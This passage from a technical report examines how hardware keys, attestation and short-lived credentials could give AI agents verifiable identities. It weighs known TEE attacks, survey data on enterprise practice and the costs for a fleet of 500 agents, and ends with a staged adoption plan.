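A rule could require high-tier agents to run in a data centre that the operator doesn't control. The insurer would then need proof of where the server is, which ordinary attestation doesn't provide. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into seven ways of tying attestation to a network connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection from a genuine server to a compromised machine.

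Sakurai's solution uses each server processor's unique number. The owner of the data centre reads the number from a record signed by the chipmaker or the chip, and signs a certificate for it. A verifier compares the number in the attestation evidence with the one in the certificate. An attacker with a stolen attestation key still fails this check, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to a processor outside the data centre. The comparison takes about five milliseconds.

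Intel and AMD have similar schemes. AMD's is for cloud providers, while Intel's should be open to any owner but covers only Intel processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) uses a TPM for the same purpose. According to Sakurai, using the TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds the TPM's own weaknesses.

This would constrain the pump manufacturer fairly well, because it would have to corrupt or deceive the data centre's staff to attach anything to the server. But Sakurai's design assumes that no attacker can physically reach the machines the organisation manages. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a rogue technician could reach them, someone could tamper with a server during delivery, and a government could demand access.

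The rule would be weakest for the largest operators. Companies such as Google and Microsoft run AI agents in their own data centres, so they would be vouching for themselves. They may also run the agents for which a high-tier rule matters most.

#### Inspection

Outside inspectors could check such data centres for added equipment. But someone can install the DDRop device in minutes, so an annual visit would prove little without seals or cameras to cover the rest of the year. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. With TEE.fail, an operator could extract the attestation key, remove the equipment before an inspection and continue forging reports afterwards.

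Inspectors would therefore need to monitor each server from the day it arrived. That might be practical for a few large data centres, but not for every manufacturer's server room.

#### Revoking affected hardware

A chipmaker can revoke the attestation key of a processor that it knows to be compromised, but an operator that extracted the key from its own processor would have no reason to report it. Even when someone reports a problem, Sakurai expects the chipmaker to take time to revoke the key. The data centre's owner could withdraw its own certificate for that machine sooner.

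The chipmaker could instead revoke every processor of an affected type. But Chuang and colleagues say their attack affects nearly all server TEEs on the market, so revoking them all would cut off many honest customers to stop a few dishonest ones.

Requiring the latest firmware isn't a dependable safeguard. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software alone can extract a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processor uses that secret to create its attestation keys, so a report that its firmware is up to date may be false.

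#### Several vendors

A rule could require matching attestations from an Intel machine and an AMD machine. This would help against a flaw in one company's products, such as the one behind Mior, but would do little against TEE.fail or DDRop, which work on both companies' machines. An operator that owned both machines could attack both for a few hundred dollars more.

Multi-party signing is a better way to constrain an operator that runs its own server. If the insurer held one share of the procurement agent's key, the manufacturer couldn't get around the 5,000-euro limit by opening its server. But the insurer would have to see every order and stay online. The shared key would restrict only actions that need a signature, and only if suppliers accepted no other key from the manufacturer.

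### Chipmakers, privacy and small developers

Even if these measures worked, a hardware rule would give chipmakers considerable power. A chipmaker, or anyone who stole its signing key, could certify TPMs or TEEs that don't exist, which would defeat both the one-device rule and attestation. A government with authority over a chipmaker could also press it to refuse certificates to foreign customers. SC Media notes that confidential computing is central to Europe's plans for sovereign clouds, but Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies.

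Drake's governing body, which would approve the makers, would have similar power. Drake acknowledges that if a company or government captured this body, the whole shared registry would suffer, and recommends giving seats to many different groups. For those who want less central control, Drake suggests private namespaces, but duplicates are hardest to detect there.

The permanent number also raises a privacy problem, because a personal agent acts for someone. If the same agent books a medical appointment and applies for a loan, the clinic and the lender could use its number to link their records about that person. This problem remains even if, as Drake argues, the reasons for letting people act under pseudonyms, such as free expression, don't apply to machines. Drake would address it by letting an agent prove its hardware tier without revealing its number. A service that allowed this could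 no longer tell whether ten visits came from ten agents or from one, so it would lose the protection against duplicates.

Small developers can still join Drake's registry with a software key. Drake suggests an initial limit of 20 such enrolments an hour from each internet address. One address could then create 480 identities a day, so many services would have good reason to restrict or refuse software-only agents.

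A rule requiring only a key-holding device would price out few developers. Requiring attestation as well could raise a hobbyist's server bill from $8 to $140 a month, based on the figures for the guardrail system. Requiring an approved data centre would exclude everyone who runs an agent on a home computer, including honest operators.

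## What enterprises run today and what compliance would take

Many companies could not follow a hardware rule for AI agents today, because they have not yet given each agent an identity of its own. A company that starts with shared passwords has four steps to take:

1. **An identity per agent:** services can tell each agent apart from other agents and from people.
2. **Short-lived credentials:** tokens and certificates expire within minutes or hours, and software replaces them.
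3. **Keys in hardware:** nobody can copy an agent's private key.
4. **Attested code:** a relying party can check which program is making a request.

A company can take a later step without the earlier ones, but it gains less. If forty agents share one key in an HSM, no thief can copy the key. But an investigator can't tell which agent signed a fraudulent order, and revoking the key stops all forty.

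### What the surveys measure

The most detailed survey covers the first two steps. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Respondents could give several answers, and only 36% said their organisation gives agents a dedicated identity. Application or workload identities, which several agents may share, were reported by 52%, and shared or generic service accounts by 43%. Another 31% said that agents act under a person's identity.

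On the second step, 20% said they replace agents' credentials continuously or at every use, and 17% said they do so daily or weekly. A third didn't know how often the credentials are replaced.

Four other surveys each provide one figure. The Cloud Security Alliance ran an earlier survey with funding from the identity company Strata. Keyfactor (2026), which sells certificate infrastructure, worked with the polling firm Wakefield Research. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers security executives. SC Media reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

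| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor's business | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit: access management for agents | 36% give agents a dedicated identity |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 285 responses, September–October 2025 | Strata: identity software | 44% use or plan to use static API keys for agents |
| Keyfactor | Cybersecurity professionals, announced January 2026 | Certificate infrastructure | 54% use digital certificates for agents |
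| Okta | Over 300 security executives | Login and identity services | Fewer than half can confidently say where their agents are |
| SANS Institute | Security professionals | Security training | 92% don't replace machine secrets every 90 days |

Most of these sponsors sell a fix for the problem their survey found, and Aembit also helped write the questions for Baron's survey. The answers may still be honest, but small differences between the percentages mean little.

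Some of the answers also seem to conflict. SANS found that 92% of firms don't replace machine secrets every 90 days, while 37% of Baron's respondents said they replace agents' credentials at least weekly. This may be because SANS asked about all machine secrets, including old database passwords, whereas an agent that logs in through OAuth receives new access tokens automatically.

Keyfactor's 54% does not measure how many companies keep agents' keys in secure hardware. Otsuka and colleagues, who cite the figure, say that companies can keep a certificate's private key in an HSM or in the operating system's key store. A company that kept all its agents' keys in plain files would still count towards the 54%. Some of the certificates may also belong to servers or groups of agents rather than to individual agents, since Baron found that far fewer companies give agents dedicated identities.

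None of these surveys reports how many agents keep their private keys in hardware or how many run attested code, and no other public survey appears to measure either. Nobody can therefore say how many companies already meet the stricter proposals.

### Two counts of exposed secrets

The figures Ganesan cites for MCP servers come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by Astrix Security, which sells credential management for agents. Skverer searched GitHub for code that looked like an MCP server and found 5,205 repositories, then used a language model to read each one's README file, where developers explain how to install and use their software. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages presumably describe around 3,600 servers.

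Besides the 53% of servers with static keys or tokens and the 8.5% with OAuth, 26.4% mentioned credentials of a type the model couldn't identify. Together these make up the 88% that the study counts as needing credentials, although Skverer warns that the model probably misclassified some servers on whether they need them. Even if every server with unidentified credentials used OAuth, OAuth's share would be 35%, still well below that of static credentials.

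However, a README describes how a developer expects people to set up public software, and a company might run it differently. For example, it might supply the API key for one of these servers from a vault. Astrix released a free tool that does this, but it then passes the key to the server in an environment variable, which the server's subprocesses can usually read.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub commits (saved code changes) in 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). The number of commits grew by 43%, so developers leaked slightly fewer secrets per commit.

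GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. The five most common types of valid secret were all bearer secrets: Google API keys (19.2%), PostgreSQL connection strings (14%), and keys for three web search and data services.

Few MCP servers could check a signature if an agent sent one. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) reports that an April 2026 scan of more than 1,900 servers found no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against resent messages in 99.4% of them. Sharif has an interest in this result, since the same document promotes a signed version of the protocol.

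### Where SPIFFE and commercial products stop

A company can complete the first two steps with SPIFFE, an open standard for giving identities to running software. Each workload gets a name made up of the company's domain and a path, such as "agent/procurement". When the procurement agent's container starts, it requests its identity from a SPIFFE service on the same machine. The service compares facts from the operating system and container platform, such as the user account and container image, with a list of registered workloads. If they match, it gives the agent a certificate or token, typically valid for an hour or less, and replaces it before it expires.

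The method doesn't require a password in the container, and Otsuka and colleagues note that it works even for agents that exist for only a few minutes. But the certificate's private key is usually in the agent's memory, so malware that can read this memory can copy the key and use it until the certificate expires. The service also relies on the operating system to report what is running, and an attacker with administrator rights can falsify that report.

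A company could fix both weaknesses by running the agent in a TEE and issuing its SPIFFE certificate only after attestation, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends for its top class. According to *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck*, nobody does this at scale. The slides give Uber as an example of current practice. In May 2026, Uber described a system that issues a SPIFFE identity to each agent and exchanges tokens at every hop between agents, but the service that issues the identities doesn't run in a TEE.

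Most commercial products also stop at the second step. Of the three Ganesan describes, Microsoft's product lists agents in a company's directory with a human sponsor, DigiCert's gives them certificates with a named human owner, and Cisco's authorises each tool call at a gateway. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* adds that products from Okta, BeyondTrust, Cequence and ServiceNow lack hardware attestation. Its author campaigns for confidential computing and made the list in June, so a buyer should confirm this with the vendors.

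Two vendors have gone further. Culea (2026), in *Delegated authority, running locally*, sets out a design by the password-manager company 1Password for agents on a user's own computer:

1. A trusted app on the computer keeps a private key in the TPM, or in the Secure Enclave on Apple machines.
2. When an agent asks for a credential, the app has the operating system verify which company signed the agent's program.
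3. The app uses its hardware key to sign a SPIFFE token for the agent, valid for ten minutes or less.
4. The agent exchanges this token, together with proof that the user has logged in, for an access token that names both the user and the agent.

The hardware in this design protects the app's key, while the agent receives only bearer tokens. The design would therefore fail a rule requiring every agent to have its own hardware key, even though a stolen access token would work for at most about 15 minutes. 1Password has built part of the design into a product for Anthropic's Claude, but Culea says no company has yet shipped all of it.

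DigiCert has tied a certificate to attested code. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* shows the log of a deployment in which a confidential virtual machine produced a signed measurement and received a certificate linked to it. A key service released the decryption key for the machine's AI model only after the certificate was issued. The certificate was valid for 90 days, but a relying party that checked only the certificate would learn only what the machine had loaded on the first day. DigiCert therefore also repeats the attestation and stops releasing keys if the measurements change.

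### Where hardware keys are already normal

Certification authorities have used HSMs for decades. The CA/Browser Forum, which wrote the hardware rule for code signing, also requires public certification authorities to keep their signing keys in certified devices. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers commonly use HSMs, multi-party signing or both, because a thief with a copied key could make irreversible transfers within minutes. Banks use payment HSMs to check card PINs.

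These organisations have a few valuable keys, which last for years and sign one kind of message. The recipients already know how to check the signatures. A company's agents may need hundreds of keys, each worth little and useful for an afternoon, to reach services, most of which require a password.

Web certificates show a way around this difference. The certificate authority keeps its key in an HSM, but most websites keep their own private keys in ordinary files and replace their certificates regularly. Browsers accept this because a thief with one website's key can impersonate only that website, while the authority's key would let them impersonate any website. A company could likewise keep the key that issues its agents' credentials in hardware and the agents' own keys in software.

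### Obstacles to a hardware rule

The most common obstacle is a service that accepts only bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many MCP tools ask users for long-lived API keys because the services behind them don't support OAuth. OAuth tokens are also bearer secrets unless the service supports an extension such as DPoP, which also requires the agent to sign each request with a private key.

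The operator can put a gateway between the agent and such a service. The agent proves its identity to the gateway with a hardware key, and the gateway adds the API key to the outgoing request. The agent never receives the API key, so it can't leak it, but the gateway still has to store it. Ganesan's design rates any such action at AL1 or lower, so a company that required AL2 for every action couldn't use the service.

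Startup time is a problem when short-lived agents must be attested. On the Omega platform, starting and attesting an agent in its own confidential virtual machine takes about 43 seconds, so an agent that then worked for two minutes would spend about a quarter of its total time on startup and attestation.

Most laptops have a TPM or similar chip, but as Culea points out, they don't by default give outsiders hardware-backed proof of which program is running. Other programs running under the same user account can also read an agent's memory. 1Password's check of the program's signature helps, but if the agent is a script, the signature may cover only the interpreter that runs it, not the script itself. One advantage of a laptop over a server is that the user is usually present to approve sensitive actions with a passkey.

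Many companies also rent their models, which they can't attest unless the provider offers attestation. Trzupek notes that even for models companies run themselves, there is no common format for publishing the expected measurements of model weights, as there is for firmware. A rule that required attestation of "the agent" would therefore have to state whether that includes the model.

Frequent software updates make attestation laborious for relying parties. If the pump manufacturer updates its runtime weekly and 40 suppliers each check the measurement, the suppliers would have to enter 2,080 new reference values a year between them. Old and new versions run side by side during each update, so suppliers must temporarily accept both values. If a supplier forgets to remove the old one, an attacker can start an outdated runtime with a known flaw and pass the check. The manufacturer could reduce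 the work by putting only its spending limits and signing code in the TEE, because these change less often. The suppliers could also rely on one shared verifier, but they would all have to trust it.

The shared verifier would need to handle several kinds of evidence, because cloud providers' attestation systems don't work together. According to *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each connect attestation to the release of secrets within their own cloud, but no portable method links attestation to an agent's identity across clouds. Ganesan would convert each maker's evidence into a standard format with a single assurance level. Suppliers then wouldn't have to learn every format, but they would lose details such as the firmware version unless the converter passed them on.

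Few companies have staff who could build all this, and many haven't decided who is responsible for it. In Baron's survey, 28% said the security team has primary responsibility for agents' identity and access, 21% named developers and 19% the IT department. Only 9% named a specialist identity team, and another 9% said nobody was clearly responsible. A fifth of respondents estimated that authentication for a typical agent takes four to ten days of engineering, and 7% said more. These estimates cover all kinds of credentials, so hardware and attestation could well add to them.

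Older equipment may not support attestation. Trzupek gives the example of hospital scanners that regulators cleared years ago in a fixed configuration. Some lack a TPM, and hospitals can't easily take the scanners out of service. A software imitation can replace the missing TPM, but it doesn't provide a physical root of trust.

### A fleet of 500 agents

Suppose a logistics company runs 500 agents that each make 20 signed calls a minute. Together they need

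$\frac{500 \times 20}{60} \approx 167$

signatures a second, or 14.4 million a day. The company could arrange this in three ways.

#### A hardware key for each agent

Each agent signs once every three seconds, which even a smart card can manage. Capacity becomes a problem when agents share a chip. A TPM that makes ten signatures a second can serve at most 30 of these agents, so the company would need at least 17 servers. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, however, each request through a TPM took 350 milliseconds. At that speed, one TPM could serve only eight agents, and the company would need 63 servers.

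A TPM can handle a separate key for each agent on its server, which is enough to satisfy most rules. But Drake's registry allows only one identity per device, so 500 identities would require 500 devices. Using USB security keys at $30 each would cost $15,000, and the company would have to connect them all and choose a model that doesn't require a touch for each signature.

#### A shared HSM service

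The company could instead keep all 500 keys in a network HSM or a cloud key service. Many of these can make hundreds or thousands of signatures a second, so 167 should be manageable, but the company would have to check the speed for its algorithm and the provider's quota. It would also need a second device in case the first failed.

The agents would make 432 million signatures in 30 days, so a charge of ten cents per 10,000 signatures would come to about $4,300 a month.

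Each agent also needs its own login, limited to its own key. If all 500 agents used the same password, an attacker who hijacked one could sign as any other.

#### An enclave that issues short-lived certificates

In the third arrangement, each agent creates a temporary key pair in its own memory. A service inside an enclave checks the agent's identity, much as a SPIFFE service does, and signs a certificate that lasts ten minutes. The agent then signs its own calls on an ordinary processor.

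The enclave signs only 50 certificates a minute, because each one covers 200 calls. If the agents renew their certificates halfway through, it signs 100 a minute. Even a TPM could keep up with that, so the company could store the issuing key in almost any device.

This saving leaves the agents' own keys less protected. A thief who copied one from memory could use it from another machine until its certificate expired, and might make far more than 200 calls in that time. Also, if the enclave failed and nobody restored it within a few minutes, the agents' certificates would start to expire and services would refuse their calls.

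#### Which rule each arrangement would satisfy

| Rule | Hardware key for each agent | Shared HSM service | Enclave that issues certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity | Yes | Yes, with separate keys and logins | Yes |
| Credentials expire within an hour | Only with short-lived certificates as well | Only with short-lived certificates as well | Yes |
| Nobody can export the agent's key | Yes | Yes | No |
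| The agent's key is in certified hardware | If the chip model has a certificate | Yes, with a certified HSM | No, though the issuing key could be |
| Each identity has its own device | With 500 devices | No | No |
| Relying parties can attest the agent's code | Partly, from the TPM's record of what started | No | No, only the issuing service's code |

A shared HSM is the simplest way to satisfy a rule about certified key storage. A company without such a rule would probably do better with the issuing enclave, which needs little hardware and limits how long a stolen key works. Separate devices are worth the trouble only if a service requires one per identity.

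None of the three fully satisfies a rule that requires attested code. To comply, the company would have to run the agents themselves in TEEs and have the issuing service check each agent's attestation before signing its certificate. This would also keep the agents' keys in protected memory. It would reach the top level of Ganesan's scale and meet the Coalition's recommendation for high-risk agents, but it would still fail a rule that accepts only certified HSMs.

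The engineering effort depends more on the number of designs than on the number of agents. At four days per design, 500 separately built agents would take 2,000 working days. If the 500 agents were copies of five designs, the work would take 20 days.

### Cheaper controls first

In its guide, the Coalition for Secure AI proposes that companies adopt its controls in three phases. They first register every agent, remove shared accounts and log what agents do. They then give riskier agents short-lived tokens and make access depend on the task. In the last phase, they add continuous checks, human approval for critical actions and records of who delegated what across organisations. None of the phases includes hardware keys, although the guide recommends them for its top class of agents.

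For the pump manufacturer, a path that also includes hardware could have five stages.

**A company would need to find its agents and give each one an identity.** A hardware rule can't protect an agent that the company has forgotten. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, only 21% of organisations in the Strata-funded survey keep a real-time inventory of their agents. If each agent had its own identity, the manufacturer could tell which one placed a bad order and disable only that one.

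**The manufacturer should limit what each agent can do.** Unlike secure hardware, address lists and spending limits reduce the damage from forged quotes and honest mistakes. The manufacturer should ask its suppliers to enforce the same limits, so that the limits also apply to a thief who signs with a copied key.

**The manufacturer can replace long-lived secrets with short-lived credentials.** GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Credentials that expired after an hour would have been useless to a thief long before then, and they need no special hardware. For services that accept only API keys, the manufacturer can keep the keys in a gateway and replace them on a schedule.

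**The most valuable keys belong in hardware.** They are the key that issues credentials to agents and any key that signs software releases or large payments. A thief who copied the issuing key could create new valid credentials for as long as services trusted that key, so short credential lifetimes would be no protection. Hardware prevents this copying, and the manufacturer needs to protect only a few keys this way.

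**The manufacturer should attest code where somebody will check it.** Its own key service is the easiest place to start, because suppliers would first need to learn which measurements to expect and to trust whoever controls the server.

The manufacturer also has to decide what happens when a check fails. The Coalition for Secure AI says gateways for highly capable agents must then refuse requests, but companies should have a safe fallback, such as human approval. Trzupek warns that shutting down a scanner's AI model during a procedure could endanger the patient, and proposes running the checks at startup and between procedures. A procurement agent that failed attestation could pass its orders to a manager until someone found the cause.

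The main argument for this order is that the early stages help against more kinds of harm for less money. Attackers in the documented incidents mostly took bearer tokens or misused existing access. A company that bought HSMs first would have spent its money protecting private keys that few of its agents yet used. It would still have had to set up agent identities later, since an HSM's access rules must specify which agent may use which key.

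Some companies have good reason to adopt secure hardware sooner. A software publisher whose release keys are in source code repositories, as OpenAI's were, should move them into secure hardware at once, which the code-signing rules may already require. A company that expects a customer to demand certified HSMs should check early which models have current certificates, because new validations can take a year or more.

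Issuing short-lived credentials can also depend on hardware, because the issuing service has to know that the request for an agent's first certificate comes from one of the company's own machines. In a cloud, the provider can vouch for the machine. The manufacturer's own server needs either a hardware key or another secret stored in a file, which a thief could copy and use to request new certificates indefinitely. Most business computers already have a TPM that can hold a hardware key, so the manufacturer could prevent this in the third stage without buying anything.
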